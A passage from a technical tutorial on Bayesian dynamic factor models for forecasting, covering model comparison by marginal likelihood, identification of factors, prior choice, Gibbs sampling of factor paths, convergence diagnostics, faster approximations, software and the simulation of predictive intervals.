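p(θ* | Y) ≈ average over draws s of  p(θ* | f⁽ˢ⁾, Y)
```

The marginal likelihood equals p(Y | θ*) p(θ*) / p(θ* | Y) for any parameter value θ*. The Kalman filter gives the likelihood p(Y | θ*), and the prior density p(θ*) is known. The posterior density p(θ* | Y) is harder to compute, but the loadings, variances and factor dynamics all have standard distributions once the factors are known. Averaging their density at θ* over the simulated factor histories gives the posterior density without further simulation. Siddhartha Chib's older method needs three more simulation runs for a DFM. In a test on VARs with up to six variables, the bias of Chib's method was large enough to distort the ranking of the models once there were more than five variables. The test did not include DFMs, where no exact answer is available for comparison.

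The marginal likelihood is also sensitive to the prior. If the prior on each loading is already wide relative to the likelihood, making its standard deviation ten times larger hardly changes the estimates but lowers the log marginal likelihood by about 2.3 per loading, the natural logarithm of ten. For a factor with 100 loadings, the fall is about 230, which alone may be enough to exclude the factor from the model. With a completely flat prior, the marginal likelihood is undefined. Bai and Wang (2012), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Factor Models*, therefore use the first part of the sample to form a proper prior and compute the marginal likelihood of the rest. In a simulation with 100 series, 200 dates and two true factors, they used the first 20 dates to form the prior. The log marginal likelihood was −13,473 with two factors, against −13,659 with one and −13,708 with three.

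The log marginal likelihood measures forecasting performance because it is the sum of the model's one-step-ahead log scores, which are the logarithms of the densities the model gave to each next observation. A forecaster who cares about inflation can add up the scores for inflation alone, over recent years and at the relevant horizon. This takes a lot of computation, because every candidate model must be re-estimated at every date. The forecaster must also judge the chosen model on later data, since its winning score is partly due to luck. The number of candidates can grow quickly. *A Bayesian Gaussian Process Dynamic Factor Model* (2025) tries two, four and eight factors in its forecasting exercise on 105 US series and has 16 specifications in all.

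Researchers can also include too many factors on purpose, with a prior that shrinks the loadings of surplus factors towards zero. According to *Tutorial for Bayesian Factor Models* (2026), this is now standard practice, as is refitting the model with different numbers of factors and comparing the fits. Under the multiplicative gamma prior, the best known of these shrinkage priors, shrinkage tends to increase from one factor to the next. If the prior variance halves each time, and the loadings on the first factor have a prior standard deviation of 1, those on the tenth have 0.04, so the tenth factor contributes almost nothing unless the data strongly support it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian factorization via L1/2 shrinkage*, obtain the same pattern from a simpler prior that is easier to sample from. *A Flexible Approach to Augmenting a Bayesian VAR with Nonlinear Factors*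 (2025) shrinks by series as well as by factor in a forecasting model, so one series can keep its loading on a factor that the others have dropped. An advantage of including surplus factors is that predictive intervals reflect uncertainty about how many factors matter, because that number varies across the draws.

The most important lag to include is the one in the idiosyncratic components, and it may be the easiest to overlook. Bai and Wang simulated 50 series over 200 dates with two factors and idiosyncratic components of varying persistence, then estimated the model with and without an idiosyncratic lag. When the components kept 0.8 of their value each period, the estimates from the model without the lag had R² of 0.72 and 0.17 for the two true factors, compared with 0.89 and 0.81 for the model with it. With a persistence of 0.5 there was little difference, and with none the extra parameters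 did almost no harm. Every DFM for macroeconomic data should therefore have at least one idiosyncratic lag.

### Fixing the factors

Even after the data and the dimensions are chosen, the factors are not unique. Suppose output loads only on factor f₁, prices only on f₂, and employment equally on both. Two new factors, g₁ = 0.6f₁ + 0.8f₂ and g₂ = −0.8f₁ + 0.6f₂, give the same fitted values if the loadings are changed to match. At a date when f is (2, 1), g is (2, −1).

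| | Loadings on f₁, f₂ | Loadings on g₁, g₂ | Common component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1, 0 | 0.6, −0.8 | 2 |
| Prices | 0, 1 | 0.8, 0.6 | 1 |
| Employment | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.7, −0.1 | 1.5 |

Both versions give the same common components at every date, so no data can distinguish them. If the shocks to f₁ and f₂ are independent with variance one, so are the shocks to g₁ and g₂. The factor VAR changes to match. If f₁ keeps 0.9 of its value each quarter, f₂ keeps 0.3, and neither affects the other, then g₁ has a coefficient of 0.52 on its own value in the previous quarter and −0.29 on that of g₂.

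If the covariance of the shocks is also free, any invertible 2 × 2 matrix can transform the factors in this way. Such a matrix has four entries, so it takes four restrictions to leave only one version of the factors, and q² restrictions for q factors. Bai and Wang offer two schemes. In one, the factor shocks are independent with variance one, and the current loadings of the first q series form a lower triangle with positive numbers on the diagonal. The first series then responds within the period only to the first factor, the second only to the first two, and so on. In the other, each of the first q series loads one for one on its own factor and not at all on the others, and the covariance of the shocks is unrestricted. Neither scheme restricts the lagged loadings or the factor VAR. Treating lagged factors as separate static factors would take (2q)² restrictions with one lag, or 16 for two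 factors.

The positive diagonal fixes the sign of each factor. Changing the sign of a factor and all its loadings leaves the fit unchanged, so without a sign restriction the posterior consists of mirror images. If the sampler moves between them, a loading may be 0.9 in half the draws and −0.9 in the other half, and its average of zero is meaningless. Amisano and Geweke use the triangular zeros with unit variances but state no sign restriction, which leaves eight mirror images for three factors. Researchers can also correct the draws after sampling. *Sparse Bayesian Factor Analysis when the Number of Factors is Unknown* (2018) puts the factors in a standard order in each draw and flips any whose leading loading is negative. *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models* (2020) first rotates each draw so that every series loads mainly on one factor.

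The signs of the factors and loadings don't affect forecasts, because each draw's forecast multiplies its own loadings by its own factors. Rotations don't affect forecasts either if the prior density is the same for all rotations. One condition for this, given in *Variational Inference of Dynamic Factor Models with Arbitrary Missing Data* (2022), is that the coefficients a rotation mixes have independent priors with mean zero and equal variance.

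Triangular restrictions break that symmetry, so the order of the series can matter. Amisano and Geweke's prior gives every free loading a variance of 10. If the factors had variance one, the expected common variance would depend on a series' position in the list, at 10 for the first, 20 for the second and 30 for each of the others. *Order-invariant prior specification in Bayesian factor analysis* (2014) removes this dependence with a modified prior that keeps the triangular restrictions. The order also matters if the first series hardly responds to any factor, because it then cannot define one. *Bayesian inference for latent factor GARCH models* (2015) notes that the loadings jump when the common components pass through such cases.

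Chan and Zhang tested how much the order matters by rerunning all their forecasts under eight orderings of countries and indicators. They conclude that the forecast error is practically invariant, varying by less than 6 percent at every horizon. But in their table it varies by 5.2 percent one quarter ahead, 5.5 percent a year ahead and 8.3 percent two years ahead. The first two figures are larger than the model's advantage over its benchmark, a factor model without dynamics, which was 2.5 percent at one quarter and 4.3 percent at a year. All eight orderings beat the benchmark at those two horizons. At two years, the ordering they chose in advance does slightly worse than the benchmark, and two of the other orderings do better.

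A likely reason is that their model also requires each factor to follow its own autoregression. In the example above, f₁ and f₂ meet that requirement and g₁ and g₂ do not. Because this requirement rules out most rotations, a zero in the loadings becomes a real restriction on the data, and its effect depends on which series gets the zero. Choices that seem only to label the factors can matter in other models too. *Risk in a Data-Rich Model* ties each of its seven factors to a named series, such as the one-year Treasury rate, and warns that in a nonlinear model different anchors produce different factor dynamics. Forecasters should use a symmetric prior if they don't care about naming the factors, and try several orderings if they do.

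### The priors

Amisano and Geweke's model has three factors, with two lags for the factors and two for each idiosyncratic component. They chose these numbers after preliminary investigations. The variances of the factor shocks are fixed at one, so they add no parameters.

| Parameters | Number | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Loadings (12 × 3, less 3 zeros) | 33 | Normal, mean 0, variance 10 |
| Intercepts | 12 | Normal, mean 0, variance 10 |
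| Factor VAR coefficients (2 × 3 × 3) | 18 | Normal, mean 0, variance 1 |
| Idiosyncratic autoregressive coefficients | 24 | Normal, mean 0, variance 1 |
| Idiosyncratic precisions, h = 1/σ² | 12 | 0.4h is chi-squared with 4 degrees of freedom |

The total is 99. The paper's equations put the intercept with the factors, which would give three intercepts, but the prior and the total both imply one for each series.

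The prior on the loadings is close to flat, since a standard deviation of 3.2 allows one typical factor shock to move a series by several percentage points. The prior on the precisions carries as much information as four observations with an average squared shock of 0.1. It puts the standard deviation of an idiosyncratic shock between about 0.2 and 0.9 with 95 percent probability. This range suits inflation, which had a standard deviation of about 0.6 between 1966 and 1984, much better than investment growth, which had one of 2.7. With 60 or more quarters of data, this prior does little harm, but a tighter one would be harmful, which is another reason to standardise the series.

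The priors on the autoregressive coefficients need the most care because they control persistence. If a single factor has one lag with coefficient φ and shocks of variance one, its forecast variance h quarters ahead is 1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ²⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾. The table gives the corresponding standard deviations.

| φ | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 20 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
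| 1.00 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 1.02 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 5.5 |

The choice makes no difference one quarter ahead but changes the width of the interval more than threefold five years ahead. The data are of limited help in making it, because with 100 quarters and a true φ of 0.95, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.03, which puts a random walk less than two standard errors away. The prior therefore has a large influence on long-horizon intervals, which are narrower if it is centred on zero and wider if it is centred on a random walk. Under Amisano and Geweke's prior, a single coefficient has a 32 percent chance of lying outside −1 to 1, and with three factors and two lags most draws from the prior describe explosive factors. This matters little for their forecasts, which are only one quarter ahead.

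Researchers disagree about whether to exclude explosive values. Chan and Zhang restrict each factor's coefficient to lie between −1 and 1. Bai and Wang impose no such limit, arguing that if the factors are stationary, the posterior should reflect it. Their approach is sensible when the aim is to learn about the factors. But in forecasts several years ahead, a few explosive draws can dominate the tails of the forecast distribution, so a forecaster who has already transformed the data to remove trends has good reason to exclude them.

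Economic theory can also supply a prior. Bäurle (2008), in *Priors from DSGE Models for Dynamic Factor Analysis*, uses a small dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model of output, inflation and interest rates, in which households and firms plan ahead. The method estimates the factor VAR as if data simulated from the DSGE model had been added to the sample, and a larger artificial sample gives the theory more weight. The prior on the loadings links each group of series to output, inflation or interest rates, which also picks a rotation of the factors without forcing any loading to be exactly zero.

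On US data from 1985 to 2007, this prior gave better forecasts of output series than the Minnesota prior, a standard prior that shrinks a VAR towards simple separate processes for each variable. Results for prices and interest rates were mixed, and putting very heavy weight on the theory made forecasts worse. The evidence is weakened because Bäurle did not re-estimate the model at each forecast origin, so the parameter estimates already used data from the period being forecast.

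### Correlated idiosyncratic components

All the priors above assume that the idiosyncratic components are uncorrelated with one another. If they are correlated, extra factors will absorb the correlation, and the estimated number of factors will be too high.

In *Bayesian Estimation of the Eigenstructure in High-Dimensional Approximate Factor Models*, Kim and Lee (2026) allow a full covariance matrix for the idiosyncratic components. They bound its eigenvalues to keep it separate from the common part, so no combination of idiosyncratic components can vary as much as a strong factor. They also avoid the rotation problem by putting the prior directly on the covariance that the factors generate, with every orientation equally likely, so no series has to come first. The model treats dates as independent, so forecasting takes a second step, a FAVAR with the estimated factors. Its forecasts were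 competitive with those from principal components at medium and long horizons.

Chan and Zhang use the layout of their panel, in which each quarter's data form a table with a row for each country and a column for each indicator:

```
Y(t) = A F(t) B′ + E(t)
```

A holds a loading for each country, B holds loadings for each indicator, and F(t) is a small table of factors. The response of a country's indicator to a factor is the product of the two loadings. Japan's loading is 0.29 and that of the United States is 1, so Japanese GDP, prices and exports all respond to the common factors 29 percent as much as the corresponding American series. With two factors, the model needs 39 loadings instead of 380. The idiosyncratic covariance has the same product form, which cuts its parameters from 18,145 to 244 and still allows neighbouring countries and related indicators to move together.

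The table shows the best log marginal likelihood for each type of model, from 115 quarters of data. "Vector" means an ordinary DFM for all 190 series.

| Loadings | Idiosyncratic components | Best factor dimension | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | Uncorrelated | 5 | −22,944 |
| Matrix | Uncorrelated | 3 × 3, the largest tried | −23,012 |
| Matrix | Correlated | 1 × 2 | −17,930 |
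| Vector | Uncorrelated, changing volatility | 5 | −20,862 |
| Matrix | Correlated, changing volatility | 1 × 2 | −16,140 |

Allowing the idiosyncratic components to be correlated reduces the number of factors from nine, and perhaps more, to two. The extra factors were evidently capturing links such as the one between the French and Italian economies, whose idiosyncratic components have a correlation of 0.57. The correlation also accounts for most of the advantage of more than 4,700 points that Chan and Zhang report for the matrix model over the vector model, because only the matrix model allows correlated components in that comparison (the last two rows of the table). When neither model allows correlation, the vector model is ahead by 68 points, so the case for the product form of the loadings is still open. The marginal likelihood also favoured the vector model in their second application,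 to 100 portfolios of US stocks.

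## Drawing the factors and parameters from the posterior

The posterior of a DFM has no formula because the model multiplies two sets of unknowns, the loadings and the factors. However, the loadings can be estimated with ordinary regressions if the factors are known, and the factors can be estimated with the Kalman filter if the parameters are known. The Gibbs sampler therefore draws each block of unknowns in turn, at random from its distribution given the data and the latest values of everything else. One round through all the blocks is called a sweep.

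If the current values are a draw from the posterior, the values after another sweep of the sampler are too. Under mild conditions, the distribution of the draws converges to the posterior from any starting point as the number of sweeps grows. Successive draws are positively correlated, however, so 10,000 sweeps provide less information about the posterior than 10,000 independent draws.

### One sweep

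Take a model with one lag in each idiosyncratic component and factor shocks of variance one. The priors are normal for the loadings λᵢ of each series, with mean m₀ and variance V₀, for its autoregressive coefficient ρᵢ (mean r₀, variance R₀), and for each row φⱼ of the factor VAR (mean c₀, variance C₀). The prior for the idiosyncratic variance is inverse gamma with parameters a₀ and b₀, which means that 1/σᵢ² has a gamma distribution. Principal components supply starting values for the factors. As in the state-space form described earlier, subtracting ρᵢ times the previous value removes the autocorrelation:

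```
ỹᵢ(t) = yᵢ(t) − ρᵢ yᵢ(t−1)        gᵢ(t) = f(t) − ρᵢ f(t−1)
```

A sweep then has five steps.

1. **Loadings.** For each series, regress ỹᵢ on gᵢ and draw

```
λᵢ ~ N(mᵢ, Vᵢ)
Vᵢ = ( V₀⁻¹ + Σₜ gᵢ(t) gᵢ(t)′ / σᵢ² )⁻¹
mᵢ = Vᵢ ( V₀⁻¹ m₀ + Σₜ gᵢ(t) ỹᵢ(t) / σᵢ² )
```

2. **Idiosyncratic variances.** Compute the residuals εᵢ(t) = ỹᵢ(t) − λᵢ′gᵢ(t) with the new loadings and draw

```
σᵢ² ~ inverse gamma( a₀ + (T−1)/2 ,  b₀ + ½ Σₜ εᵢ(t)² )
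```

3. **Idiosyncratic autoregressions.** Compute vᵢ(t) = yᵢ(t) − λᵢ′f(t), regress it on its own previous value and draw

```
ρᵢ ~ N(rᵢ, Rᵢ)
Rᵢ = ( 1/R₀ + Σₜ vᵢ(t−1)² / σᵢ² )⁻¹
rᵢ = Rᵢ ( r₀/R₀ + Σₜ vᵢ(t−1) vᵢ(t) / σᵢ² )
```

4. **Factor VAR.** Stack the p lags of the factors into x(t), regress each factor on x(t) and draw

```
φⱼ ~ N(cⱼ, C)
C  = ( C₀⁻¹ + Σₜ x(t) x(t)′ )⁻¹
cⱼ = C ( C₀⁻¹ c₀ + Σₜ x(t) fⱼ(t) )
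```

5. **Factors.** Draw the whole path f(1), …, f(T) from its distribution given the data and all the parameters.

In steps 1, 3 and 4 the posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the least-squares estimate, weighted by their precisions. Suppose there is one factor, the sum of gᵢ(t)² is 200, σᵢ² is 0.5 and the least-squares loading is 0.6. The least-squares estimate then has a precision of 200/0.5 = 400. A prior with mean 0 and variance 1 has a precision of 1, so the posterior mean stays at about 0.6. A prior with mean 0 and variance 0.001, such as a shrinkage prior might give a surplus factor, has a precision of 1,000 and reduces the posterior mean to 0.17.

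Identification restrictions on the loadings of a single series are easy to impose. Where a loading is fixed at zero, the regression omits that factor, and where one must be positive, the sampler redraws until it is. Restrictions that link the loadings of different series are harder, and Bai and Wang impose them by stacking all the series into one large regression with fewer free coefficients. If the covariance matrix of the factor shocks is free, step 4 also draws it from an inverse Wishart distribution, the matrix version of the inverse gamma.

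The start of the sample can complicate steps 3 and 4. If the first factor value is modeled as a draw from the factor's long-run distribution, its variance is 1/(1 − φ²), which depends on the coefficient φ in a way that an ordinary regression ignores. The sampler then treats the regression draw as a proposal and accepts it with a probability that depends on how well the new coefficient explains the first value; otherwise it keeps the old one. Amisano and Geweke use this Metropolis-Hastings step for both sets of autoregressive coefficients. Bai and Wang avoid it by giving the initial factors a distribution that does not depend on the parameters. With 200 dates, the choice matters little unless the factor is close to a random walk.

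### Drawing the factor path

The simplest way to carry out step 5 would be to draw one date's factor at a time, given its neighbours. This works badly when the factors are persistent. If last quarter's factor and next quarter's are both close to 2, the current one can't move far from 2, so the path as a whole changes very slowly from sweep to sweep. In 1994 Chris Carter and Robert Kohn, and separately Sylvia Frühwirth-Schnatter, showed how to draw the entire path at once. Their method rests on the factorisation

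```
p( f(1), …, f(T) | Y ) = p( f(T) | Y ) · Πₜ p( f(t) | f(t+1), y(1), …, y(t) )
```

where the product runs over t from 1 to T − 1. In a model with one lag, the data after date t depend on f(t) only through f(t+1). Once f(t+1) is known, later data say nothing more about f(t).

The algorithm makes one pass forward and one backward. For a single factor with one lag and idiosyncratic components without autocorrelation, the formulas are

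```
Forward, for t = 1, …, T:
  predict   a(t) = φ m(t−1)
            W(t) = φ² P(t−1) + 1
  update    P(t) = ( 1/W(t) + Σᵢ λᵢ²/σᵢ² )⁻¹
            m(t) = P(t) ( a(t)/W(t) + Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ(t)/σᵢ² )

Backward: draw f(T) ~ N( m(T), P(T) ), then for t = T−1, …, 1:
            Ω(t) = ( 1/P(t) + φ² )⁻¹
            f(t) ~ N( Ω(t) ( m(t)/P(t) + φ f(t+1) ) , Ω(t) )
```

The forward pass is the Kalman filter, which computes m(t) and P(t), the mean and variance of the factor given the data up to date t. With ten series, loadings of 0.5, idiosyncratic variances of one and φ = 0.8, the variance of the factor settles at 1.19 before the filter uses the current date's data and at 0.30 afterwards. Suppose the filter's mean for some date is 1.0, which predicts 0.8 for the next date, and the backward pass has already drawn 1.8 for that next date. Conditioning on the drawn value raises the current date's mean from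 1.0 to 1.2 and lowers its variance from 0.30 to 0.25, and the factor for the current date is drawn from a normal distribution with this new mean and variance.

The factors at all dates have to be drawn jointly. If each date were drawn separately from its own distribution given the full sample, its spread would be right, but errors at neighbouring dates would be independent and the path would be too jagged. The persistence estimated in step 4 would then be too low, and long-horizon forecasts would return to the mean too fast.

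When the factor VAR has several lags, Bai and Wang draw only the oldest factor in each state, because the backward pass has already drawn the others. With two lags, for example, the state at date t contains f(t) and f(t−1), and f(t) is already known from the state at t + 1. Drawing the whole state would require inverting a singular matrix. Bai and Wang also run the filter in square-root form, which works with the square root of the variance matrix, because rounding errors in the ordinary formulas can produce variances that are not positive. With 200 series and 200 dates, 10,000 sweeps took less than 20 minutes on a laptop with two gigabytes of memory.

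### Two other ways to draw the path

In 2002, James Durbin and Siem Jan Koopman proposed a method that replaces the backward draws with artificial data. At each sweep, the program simulates a factor path and a panel from the model at the current parameter values. It then estimates the artificial path from the artificial panel with a smoother, which uses forward and backward recursions to compute the mean of each factor value given all the data. The smoother's error is the artificial path minus its estimate. In a linear model with normal shocks, the distribution of this error doesn't depend on the data, so adding the error to the smoother's estimate from the real data gives a valid draw. For example, if the artificial factor at some date is 0.7, its estimate is 0.4 and the estimate from the real data is 1.2, the draw is 1.2 + (0.7 − 0.4) = 1.5.

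The third method does without the recursions. Chan and Jeliazkov (2009), in *Efficient simulation and integrated likelihood estimation in state space models*, stack the factor values of all dates into one long vector and work with its precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix. For three dates, φ = 0.8 and unit variances, the precision matrix of the factors before seeing any data is

```
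      [  1.64  −0.80   0    ]
K  =  [ −0.80   1.64  −0.80 ]
      [  0     −0.80   1    ]
```

The corner entries are zero because the first and third values are independent given the second. In the covariance matrix the same entry is 0.64. With more dates, K still has non-zero entries only on the diagonal and next to it, which makes it a banded matrix. The idiosyncratic components are independent over time in this example, so the data add to the diagonal alone:

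```
P = K + ( Σᵢ λᵢ²/σᵢ² ) I          b(t) = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ(t)/σᵢ²
solve  P f̂ = b                    for the mean
factor P = C′C, solve  C x = u    with u ~ N(0, I)
f = f̂ + x
```

Because C is upper triangular, we can solve for x by back substitution, starting from the last date. The resulting x has covariance P⁻¹. C is also zero outside the band, so we can skip nearly all the arithmetic. With 240 quarters and three factors, P has 720 rows. Factoring a full matrix of that size takes about 124 million operations. With one lag, the non-zero entries of P lie within five places of the diagonal, and factoring it takes only about 30,000 operations.

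That comparison overstates the method's speed advantage, because the Kalman filter also works date by date and never handles the full matrix. Chan and Jeliazkov found run times 20 to 40 percent shorter than with the filter and smoother. The method's other advantages may matter more. It takes only a few lines of code in any language with sparse matrices. Extra lags only widen the band, so the model does not need the rows that repeat past factors. Unlike Durbin and Koopman's method, it does not require simulating an artificial panel, which Chan and Jeliazkov count as an advantage when there are many series. *Precision-based sampling with missing observations* applies the approach to a factor model with gaps in the data.

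All three methods draw from the same distribution, so the choice between them affects computing time and the risk of programming errors but not the forecasts.

### The monograph and code of Koop and Korobilis

Koop and Korobilis wrote their 2010 monograph for practitioners and deliberately made its treatment of factor models modular. The course slides *Bayesian Inference in Factor Models* summarize the same approach. As a quick approximation, the forecaster can treat principal components as the factors, as in the two-step method. The full analysis uses the sampler above, with Carter and Kohn's algorithm in step 5 and any prior developed for VARs in step 4. The monograph covers several such priors, including the Minnesota prior and one that gives each coefficient some probability of being practically zero.

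Koop and Korobilis generally recommend shrinkage, which they find greatly benefits both forecasting and estimation. They add that when the data are few relative to the parameters, the prior has more influence and needs great care. The basic DFM in the slides has idiosyncratic components without autocorrelation. The slides describe autocorrelation as usual and easy to add. It is easy to program, since it only adds step 3, but Bai and Wang's simulations, described in the previous section, show that a forecaster shouldn't leave it out.

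A FAVAR needs only small changes to the sampler. If it includes the central bank's interest rate, the regressions in step 1 gain the interest rate as a regressor, and step 4 estimates a VAR for the factors and the interest rate together. In step 5 the interest rate is part of the state but has no measurement error, so the sampler draws only the factors. More loadings must also be fixed at zero, because otherwise adding a multiple of the interest rate to a factor and adjusting the other loadings would leave the fit unchanged. The example in the slides uses 115 quarterly US series from 1959 to 2006, two factors and two lags, with inflation, unemployment and the interest rate as observed variables.

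The monograph's programs are in Matlab. Koop's *Computer Code* page has programs for static and dynamic factor models, the FAVAR, and a FAVAR with changing coefficients. A manual gives every conditional distribution, which is useful because the monograph only outlines some of the algorithms. Most of the programs can load a data set or generate an artificial one. The artificial data is a good starting point for new users because they can compare the estimates with the true values.

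Such a test is worth doing with any sampler, since a program with a wrong conditional distribution can run smoothly and converge to the wrong answer. For example, Koop and Korobilis report on their *code for vars* page that they had to amend the routines for changing volatility after a 2013 correction showed that two of the steps were in the wrong order. They also warn that simulation methods are "inherently less robust than analytic econometric methods" and that nothing in the code prevents misuse.

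### Checking convergence

The early sweeps depend on the starting values, so researchers discard them as burn-in. Amisano and Geweke ran 65,000 iterations for their 12-series model, discarded the first 15,000 and kept every fifth of the rest, which left 10,000 draws. They did this for each of 184 forecast origins, for a total of about 12 million iterations. Bai and Wang discarded the first 5,000 of 10,000 sweeps and found that a chain of 100,000 gave basically the same results.

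A trace plot, which shows the value of one unknown at each sweep, is the basic tool for judging whether a run is long enough. A good trace is a band of noise around a constant level. During burn-in, the trace drifts from its starting value towards that level. It's safer to run several chains from widely different starting points and plot them together, because a single chain can stay in the wrong region for a long time and look stable.

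When no restriction fixes a factor's sign, the sign can flip during sampling, causing sudden jumps in the trace of a loading and two peaks in its histogram. The factor and all its loadings change sign in the same sweep, so the common component does not jump. To change sign, the chain has to pass through values where the factor has little effect, so flips are most likely when the factor is weak. With a strong factor, each chain usually keeps the sign it started with, and the problem is visible only when several chains are compared.

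When a sampler mixes slowly, meaning it moves slowly around the posterior, its traces show long waves. In a DFM, the cause is often the scale of the factors. The data determine the product of loadings and factors well, but only the assumption of unit shock variance determines how that product splits between the two. If a factor path is 5 percent too large, the regressions return loadings about 5 percent too small, and these produce another factor path that is too large. The traces of a loading and of the factor's standard deviation then move slowly in opposite directions.

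The problem gets worse with more series. Suppose a factor has no persistence, its loadings are 0.5, the idiosyncratic variances are one and the priors on the loadings are flat. The correlation between the overall scale of the loadings in one sweep and the next is then about 0.5 with four series and about 0.93 with a hundred, because with a hundred series the factor can vary very little once the loadings are given.

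The inefficiency factor measures how much autocorrelation reduces the information in the draws. It is one plus twice the sum of the draws' autocorrelations. Dividing the number of draws by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would be equally informative. If the correlation between successive draws is 0.96 and the autocorrelations decay geometrically, the inefficiency factor is 49, and 50,000 draws are worth about 1,020 independent ones. Keeping every fifth draw, as Amisano and Geweke did, reduces this only to about 1,017, so thinning saves storage and loses little information.

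Predictive intervals depend most on the tails. With 1,000 effective draws, only about 25 lie beyond each end of a 95 percent interval, and the true probability beyond each end could easily be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.5 percent. The precision is usually better than this because each simulated forecast includes future shocks drawn independently. A loading that mixes slowly also does no harm if the common component mixes well. Forecasters should therefore check the traces of the forecasts as well as those of the parameters.

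A better choice of blocks can speed up mixing. Chan and Jeliazkov compared three schemes on a model of four quarterly US series in which each series depends on one factor and on the previous quarter's values of all four. The first scheme draws every block given all the others. The second, which Siddhartha Chib, Federico Nardari and Neil Shephard developed, draws the loadings with the factors integrated out and then draws the factors, so the new loadings don't depend on the old factor path. The third also draws the coefficients on past data with the factors integrated out.

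The third scheme mixed best in runs of 100,000 draws. The coefficients on past data gained most, the factor's persistence and shock variance gained visibly, and the loadings improved less. The standard DFM has no coefficients on past data, so part of this gain would not carry over to it. Computing time would also rise steeply in larger panels, because every sweep searches for the most probable values of all the loadings together. Four series with one factor have three free loadings, whereas a hundred series with three factors have nearly 300. A remedy that needs less computation in large panels is an extra step that multiplies a factor by a random constant and divides its loadings by the same constant.

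Sometimes the chain fails to converge because the model is wrong, and a longer run won't help. In Bai and Wang's simulations, this happened when the idiosyncratic components had an autoregressive coefficient of 0.99 but the model included no idiosyncratic lag. When the model included the lag, the chain converged and recovered both factors well.

### Faster approximations

Re-estimating a model with 200 series at 184 forecast origins would take up to 61 hours at the speed Bai and Wang reported. That is tolerable for a research paper, especially as separate computers can handle separate origins, but too slow for a retailer with a hundred thousand series. The quickest way to save time is to run steps 1 to 3 in parallel across series, which requires no approximation because these steps are independent across series given the factors. Further speedups usually lose some of the posterior's uncertainty.

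Empirical Bayes methods choose some unknowns by maximising the marginal likelihood and then hold them fixed. Fixing only one or two prior variances loses little, since hundreds of loadings inform each of them. Fixing the loadings and autoregressive coefficients as well gives a plug-in forecast, whose intervals omit all parameter uncertainty. In both cases the intervals still include uncertainty about the factors, which the Kalman filter computes.

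Variational Bayes replaces the posterior with the closest distribution of a simpler form, usually one in which the factors are independent of the parameters. The algorithm updates the two parts in turn, much like the Gibbs sampler, but calculates distributions instead of drawing from them and needs far fewer rounds. Assuming independence typically understates the uncertainty about individual parameters, but it can overstate the uncertainty about the common component. For example, suppose the errors in the logarithms of a loading and a factor both have variance 1 and a correlation of −0.9. The approximation gives each a variance of 0.19. But the forecast depends on the product of the loading and the factor, whose logarithm has a true variance of 0.2, and the approximation gives 0.38.

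Splitting the model into pieces is the fastest approach. West (2019), in *Bayesian forecasting of multivariate time series*, calls the general strategy decouple/recouple: separate state-space models for each series run side by side, and a further step restores the links between them. In the version of Lavine, Cron and West (2020), in *Bayesian Computation in Dynamic Latent Factor Models*, a separate model supplies the mean b and variance B of the factor at each date. Each series then updates its own loading, with mean a and variance R, and the variance of its common component is

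```
b²R + a²B + RB
```

If the loading has mean 0.9 and variance 0.01, and the factor is independent of it with mean 2 and variance 0.25, their product, the common component, has variance 0.245. Treating the factor as known would reduce this to 0.04, the part due to uncertainty in the loading. The covariance between the common components of two series is the product of their mean loadings and the factor's variance, B.

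The method doesn't simulate the factors, and its computation grows only in proportion to the number of series. In two applications to count data, its forecasts were similar to those from simulation and took a small fraction of the computation. However, the formula assumes that the errors in the loading and the factor are independent, and the individual series don't help to estimate the factor. The second limitation matters more in macroeconomics, where the purpose of a panel is to learn about the factors from many series. With a hundred macroeconomic series and a few hundred dates, there is little reason to give up the Gibbs sampler for a final forecast. The approximations are more useful for comparing many specifications beforehand.

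### Software

The monograph's code is still the most convenient place to learn the algorithms, but Koop and Korobilis wrote it for the 2008 release of Matlab and offer no support. The Bank of England's handbook *Applied Bayesian econometrics for central bankers* (2017) teaches Gibbs sampling from linear regression up to dynamic factor models, with Matlab programs throughout. The related page *Notes and Code on Applied Bayesian Econometrics for Central Bankers* has code for FAVARs with constant and time-varying coefficients. Korobilis's *Econometric Code* page has a FAVAR for quantiles and links to Joshua Chan's programs.

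For forecasts that have to run every month, a library with active developers is a better choice. In Python, statsmodels has a DFM that handles large panels, but it gives only point estimates of the parameters. Statsmodels also has both a Durbin–Koopman simulation smoother and a precision-based one, so a user can write steps 1 to 4 and use the library for step 5. In R, the bvartools package samples directly from the posterior of a simple DFM. Stan, a general language for Bayesian models, can integrate out the factors with the Kalman filter and sample only the parameters. This avoids the slow mixing between loadings and factors, but each draw takes much longer, so it suits ten series better than a hundred.

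## Turning posterior draws into forecasts and predictive intervals

The forecaster uses each posterior draw to simulate one possible future for every series. Together the simulated futures approximate the predictive density, and two quantiles of that density are the ends of a predictive interval.

### Simulating the future

With one lag in the factors and one in each idiosyncratic component, the algorithm is

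```
for each posterior draw s = 1, …, S:
    take Λ, Φ, Σ, ρᵢ, σᵢ² and f(T) from draw s
    vᵢ(T) = yᵢ(T) − λᵢ′ f(T)                        for every series i
    for h = 1, …, H:
        draw η ~ N(0, Σ)        f(T+h)  = Φ f(T+h−1) + η
        draw εᵢ ~ N(0, σᵢ²)     vᵢ(T+h) = ρᵢ vᵢ(T+h−1) + εᵢ
                                yᵢ(T+h) = λᵢ′ f(T+h) + vᵢ(T+h)
    convert the path to the original units and store it
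```

If the model has longer lags, the simulation only needs to carry more past values forward. With 10,000 draws, the 90 percent interval for inflation four quarters ahead runs from the 500th to the 9,500th of the sorted simulated values. The probability that inflation exceeds 3 percent is the share of all 10,000 values above 3.

Every path has to use the parameters and the factors of a single draw. Draws with large factor values tend to have small loadings, so a program that paired the loadings of one draw with the factors of another would produce forecasts that are too dispersed. The line that computes vᵢ(T) matters for a similar reason. The forecaster knows the last observation, so a draw with a higher factor must have a lower idiosyncratic component. For one factor with coefficient φ, the expected value of the series in the next period is

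```
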